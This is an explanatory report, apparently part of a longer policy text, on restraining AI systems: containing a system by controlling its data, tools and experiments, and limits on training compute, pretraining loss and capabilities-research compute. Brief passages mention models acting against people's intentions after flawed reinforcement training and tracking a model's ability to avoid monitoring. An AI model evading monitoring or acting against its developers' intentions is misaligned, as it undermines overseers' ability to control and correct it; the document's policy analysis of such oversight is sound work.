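Extra compute helps most when a system can check its own work, for example by running code. AISI finds that it helps little when feedback is weak or absent. On the expert questions, repeated answers added 25 percentage points when the model was told only whether each one was right, and 9 points without that feedback. An operator may therefore restrict a system more by controlling which answers it can check than by cutting its tokens.

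As in the search for a melting point, an experiment with a yes-or-no result can at best halve the possibilities, whatever the algorithm. This makes a limit on experiments firmer than a compute cap, but it restricts only information the system doesn't already have. If training has narrowed a million possible designs down to eight, three well-chosen yes-or-no experiments are enough to identify the right one. Experiments that return a detailed measurement also provide much more information than a yes or no.

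BioEmu2 shows how far computation can go without new data. Its developers wanted to study a rare closed shape of an enzyme called phosphoglycerate kinase. They generated 4,032 structures without steering, then another 4,032 with half steered towards the closed shape, and corrected the statistics afterwards. The second set extended much further towards the rare shape. Gastegger and colleagues caution that steering recovers only what the network has learned and doesn't remove its errors. They say the model needs larger sets of good experimental data for slow processes such as binding and folding.

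Withholding data works best for new or specific facts, such as last week's laboratory results or the layout of a particular building. General knowledge is much harder to withhold because a model's weights may already contain it. Developers could leave a subject out of the training data, but they would have to do so before containment begins, and it may make the model worse at useful related work.

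Tools can matter more than any plausible change in the compute cap. Giving BioEmu to the system in the example is like giving it the results of 550 years of computation on its own processor, though only for the kinds of protein that BioEmu handles well. An operator who counts every operation but adds tools on request would therefore be controlling compute while leaving the more important factor, tools, uncontrolled.

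Limiting a contained system's access to data, emulators and laboratory results reduces its usefulness more than capping its compute does. A system with a tenth of the compute can often do the same work more slowly, but a drug-design system is of little use without protein data, an emulator or laboratory results. Its users will have good reasons to ask for all three, and each request may look harmless.

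## Limits on training compute when efficiency keeps rising

The main laws in Europe and the United States place extra duties on developers who train a model with more than a threshold amount of compute, but they don't cap training compute. Each threshold is a fixed number of operations, while reaching a given capability takes fewer operations every year, so some AI companies and researchers now propose limiting something else.

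### The thresholds in force

| Law | Threshold | Duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
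| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties for large developers, with 72 hours to report an incident |

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's count of training compute includes the later stages, in which a developer adapts a model through fine-tuning and rewards good results through reinforcement learning. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year.

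Large developers can pass these thresholds quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the capacity of the largest known data centre at 1.5 million H100 processors, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 hours at 10¹⁵ operations per second each.

### Compute as a first filter

In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained why compute appeals to governments. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect. Chips can also be counted, governments can deny people access to them, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Algorithms and data are much harder to control because people can copy them.

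In the same year Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas capability tests need a trained model and a lot of expert time. Heim and Koessler did not want regulators to use the threshold alone to decide which safety measures a developer needs.

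Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, also argued against thresholds in 2024, when no known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Small new models were beating much larger old ones, and developers were finding ways to get more out of a model after its main training. She recommended thresholds that move over time, combined with other measures of risk.

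Later developments mostly support Hooker's description of the technology. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning and longer answers rather than larger training runs.

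But this argument is weaker against a compute threshold used as a first filter than against one used as a final judgement. A filter fails when it misses a dangerous model. Regulators can make that less likely by setting the threshold low, though some developers of harmless models then have to file reports.

### A tenfold fall in 15 months

In December 2025 Anson Ho and colleagues placed many models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability, then compared the models' scores with their training compute. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so the compute needed for a given score falls by the same factor. If a capability takes C₀ operations now, then after t years it takes

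C(t) = C₀ / 6ᵗ

This falls to a tenth of C₀ when 6ᵗ = 10, which gives t = log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would then require 10²⁵.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for the cost to fall tenfold | Cost after two years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues) | 27 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
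| 10-fold | 12 months | 10²⁴ |

The price in dollars falls even faster. If a processor averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million processor-hours and costs about $140 million. According to Epoch AI, a dollar buys 49 per cent more AI chip performance each year. Combined with the sixfold gain, this cuts the cost of the same capability about ninefold each year, so after two years it would cost less than $2 million.

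The sixfold figure may not apply to every developer. Part of it comes from better training data, and companies keep many of their best methods secret, so a newcomer may lag behind. But if the first developer wasted compute, later ones can match its model with much less compute and no new ideas.

Many improvements also save more compute in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times more efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. If recent improvements work less well in smaller runs, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would take longer than 15 months. For example, it would take 20 months if efficiency rose fourfold each year. Davidson expects the effect to be small for a different question, whether AI could rapidly improve itself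 without more compute.

Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A fixed compute threshold therefore won't pick out the most advanced models for long, and regulators who want it to do so would have to raise it about fivefold a year. But if they want it to mark a particular dangerous capability, they would have to lower it about sixfold a year, so a fixed threshold would soon be out of date for that purpose too.

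A strict cap on training compute would leave about half of the recent growth in effective compute (operations multiplied by efficiency) in place, measured on a logarithmic scale. Training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 30-fold. If an agreement froze the size of training runs, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year, or 53 per cent of the current growth (log 6 / log 30 = 0.53). This assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements at the same rate, though they might find fewer if they couldn't test them in larger runs.

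### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and says that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude.

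The writer Ethan Mollick had earlier reported hearing from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, "though future models will be much bigger" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nearly two years later, most of Anthropic's new models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. If so, a 10²⁶ threshold would still cover the models most likely to be dangerous. Companies usually keep these numbers secret, so outsiders can't check.

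Anthropic now thinks that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs is too high. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), company co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently. The recommendation is more credible for this reason, since companies rarely ask for rules that they expect to affect them most.

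The disclosure also creates a problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. At the training speed assumed above, a developer needs about 32,000 processors to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but only about 3,200 to perform 10²⁵. Inspectors would find the smaller cluster much harder to spot. backslashN, a LessWrong user, gives the example of Plan A, a proposal that would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough, if they aren't already.

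Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that the newest methods make training about three times more efficient. A model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without them would still need 10²⁶ with them. That would keep monitoring useful for now, but another 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate would reduce the requirement to 10²⁵.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the low training figures, because a company also uses compute to run experiments, generate data and run the AI agents that do some of its research. A law that counts only the compute that went into one finished model leaves out most of this use. Limiting a company's total research compute would restrict the company more, though how much this would slow progress depends on how easily research effort can replace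 compute.

### Protein and weather emulators

Learned emulators need far less training compute than the models these laws target. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 cores of its TPU v3 chips, and its weather model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips. Multiplying these times by the chips' maximum speeds gives an upper limit on the operations used in training. EvolutionaryScale published the training compute for ESM3, its largest model of protein sequences and structures.

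| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | At most 7.5 × 10²¹ | At least 1,300 times lower |
| UMA, for forces between atoms (main stage) | About 10²² | About 1,000 times lower |
| GraphCast | At most 2.1 × 10²² | At least 470 times lower |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | About 9 times lower |

Counting the compute used to produce training data raises the totals a lot, but not past the thresholds. The AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation in the count. The quantum calculations in the OMol25 dataset, which UMA was trained on, took roughly 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the earlier estimate. The 4.8 million GPU-hours of simulation that produced BioEmu's training data would come to at most 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on an H100's general-purpose cores.

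These laws probably would not apply to emulators anyway, because they cover general-purpose models and a network that only forecasts weather has one purpose. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above that threshold had to report their training plans, security and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

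The biological threshold would have covered ESM3, which used about ten times the threshold amount of compute, but not AlphaFold 2. A separate threshold makes sense because a narrow model can be very good at one task with little compute. But a threshold low enough to cover AlphaFold 2 would also cover many models that pose no danger. For narrow models, the subject and the training data are probably better guides to risk than the number of operations.

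### Limiting pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring what training achieves instead of what it costs. Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, or express it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

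Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent (e⁻⁰·⁹⁹). The typical probability is 40 per cent at 0.91 and 47 per cent at 0.76. These small differences reflect large differences in what the models can do. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability reaches about 50 per cent.

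Pachocki suggests that developers agree on "common limits" for loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A limit on loss accounts for algorithmic improvements that a compute threshold misses, because an algorithm that produces a stronger pretrained model from the same number of operations also lowers the loss.

However, loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning done after pretraining. Kaplan's main objection is that models with similar losses can differ widely in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports scores from Anthropic's internal capability index. Some of the OpenAI figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese news report, and in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

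| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | Roughly the same | 127, 142.5 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so the scores are not perfectly comparable, but the settings are unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

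Kaplan has two other objections. A developer might make its loss look worse without making its model weaker, so someone would have to audit the training. And if companies can't improve pretraining, they may do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

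Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress might continue under a limit on pretraining loss. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models that had the same pretraining loss but were released at different times. Their scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 per cent as fast as the top score among all open-weight reasoning models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same ratio held for the leading closed models, a loss limit would slow the rise in their top score from 14 points a year to about 7.

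Ivanov warns that the result may not hold under an actual limit, because companies would move effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which could make the remaining progress faster than these data suggest. Even so, slowing progress by up to half is a substantial effect for a limit on a single number.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. Developers would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and independent evaluators would check these inside the companies. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to turn into a clear limit because a capability test can become too easy or miss an ability that nobody thought to test.

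### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Pachocki's data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital gives METR's range for this speed-up as four to ten times.

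When a limit would take effect depends on the rate. At the older rate, the loss would take about 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. At the newer rate, it would take less than five months. Developers who agreed on a limit of 0.70 might therefore have years to prepare for it, or only a few months.

METR found no similar acceleration in the models' measured capabilities, and researchers disagree about why. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis METR published on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Capability tests reflect this gain but pretraining loss doesn't, so the two measures can improve at different rates. METR presents this as a tentative note that had less review than its usual reports.

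The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation for the fall in loss, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research all at once. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If gw is right, the steep fall is partly a one-off recovery and should slow.

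Measurement problems could also explain some of the bend. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz notes that there isn't much of it. Newer models may divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the whole pattern, but they make it hard to compare companies, which use different test data. A shared, secret test set run by a third party would solve much of that problem.

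### Moving compute away from capabilities research

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a loss limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but consider it incomplete. They worry mainly about an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused. If a limit stops companies from training better models but not from discovering better methods, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit when someone lifts or breaks it. Others might also steal the methods in the meantime.

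A limit can be useful despite an overhang, because a year's delay gives people another year to improve monitoring and security. Larsen and colleagues count the overhang as a net harm only if the later rush does more harm than the extra time does good. But they think reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent one.

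Larsen also co-wrote an alternative. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies keep their chips but use fewer of them to make AI more capable. The proposal has four steps:

1. Each company logs all its computing work, in processor-hours, with details such as who ran it and which model and data it used.
2. The company converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the work into categories. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety.
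3. It publishes the shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In the proposal's example, a company without any limit uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities work and 19 per cent for serving customers. Under the proposal, the share for capabilities work falls to 20 per cent and the share for serving customers rises to 51 per cent. The company can therefore earn money with chips it would otherwise use for research, which may make the limit easier to accept than an outright ban on large training runs.

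This approach addresses the main weakness of a training threshold, because better algorithms come largely from experiments and the proposal cuts compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. In the example, capabilities work gets 3.3 times less compute. By the formula Whitfill and Wu use, with equal weights and research effort unchanged, research output would fall to between 47 per cent of its former level (if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5) and 60 per cent (if it is 2). This rough illustration suggests that even a large cut would slow research rather than stop it.

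The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen say they have no crisp definition and many edge cases. For example, research on making a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful. They also think the basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 20 per cent might be using 26.

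The proposal creates its own overhang, because a company could move its chips back to research at any time. A limit on the share of compute also weakens as companies buy more chips. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If a company's compute grew at that rate, 20 per cent of it would equal 66 per cent of the original amount after about 16 months. An agreement could avoid this by limiting the number of processor-hours instead of the share, since companies would already have to convert processor-hours to a common unit for the disclosure.
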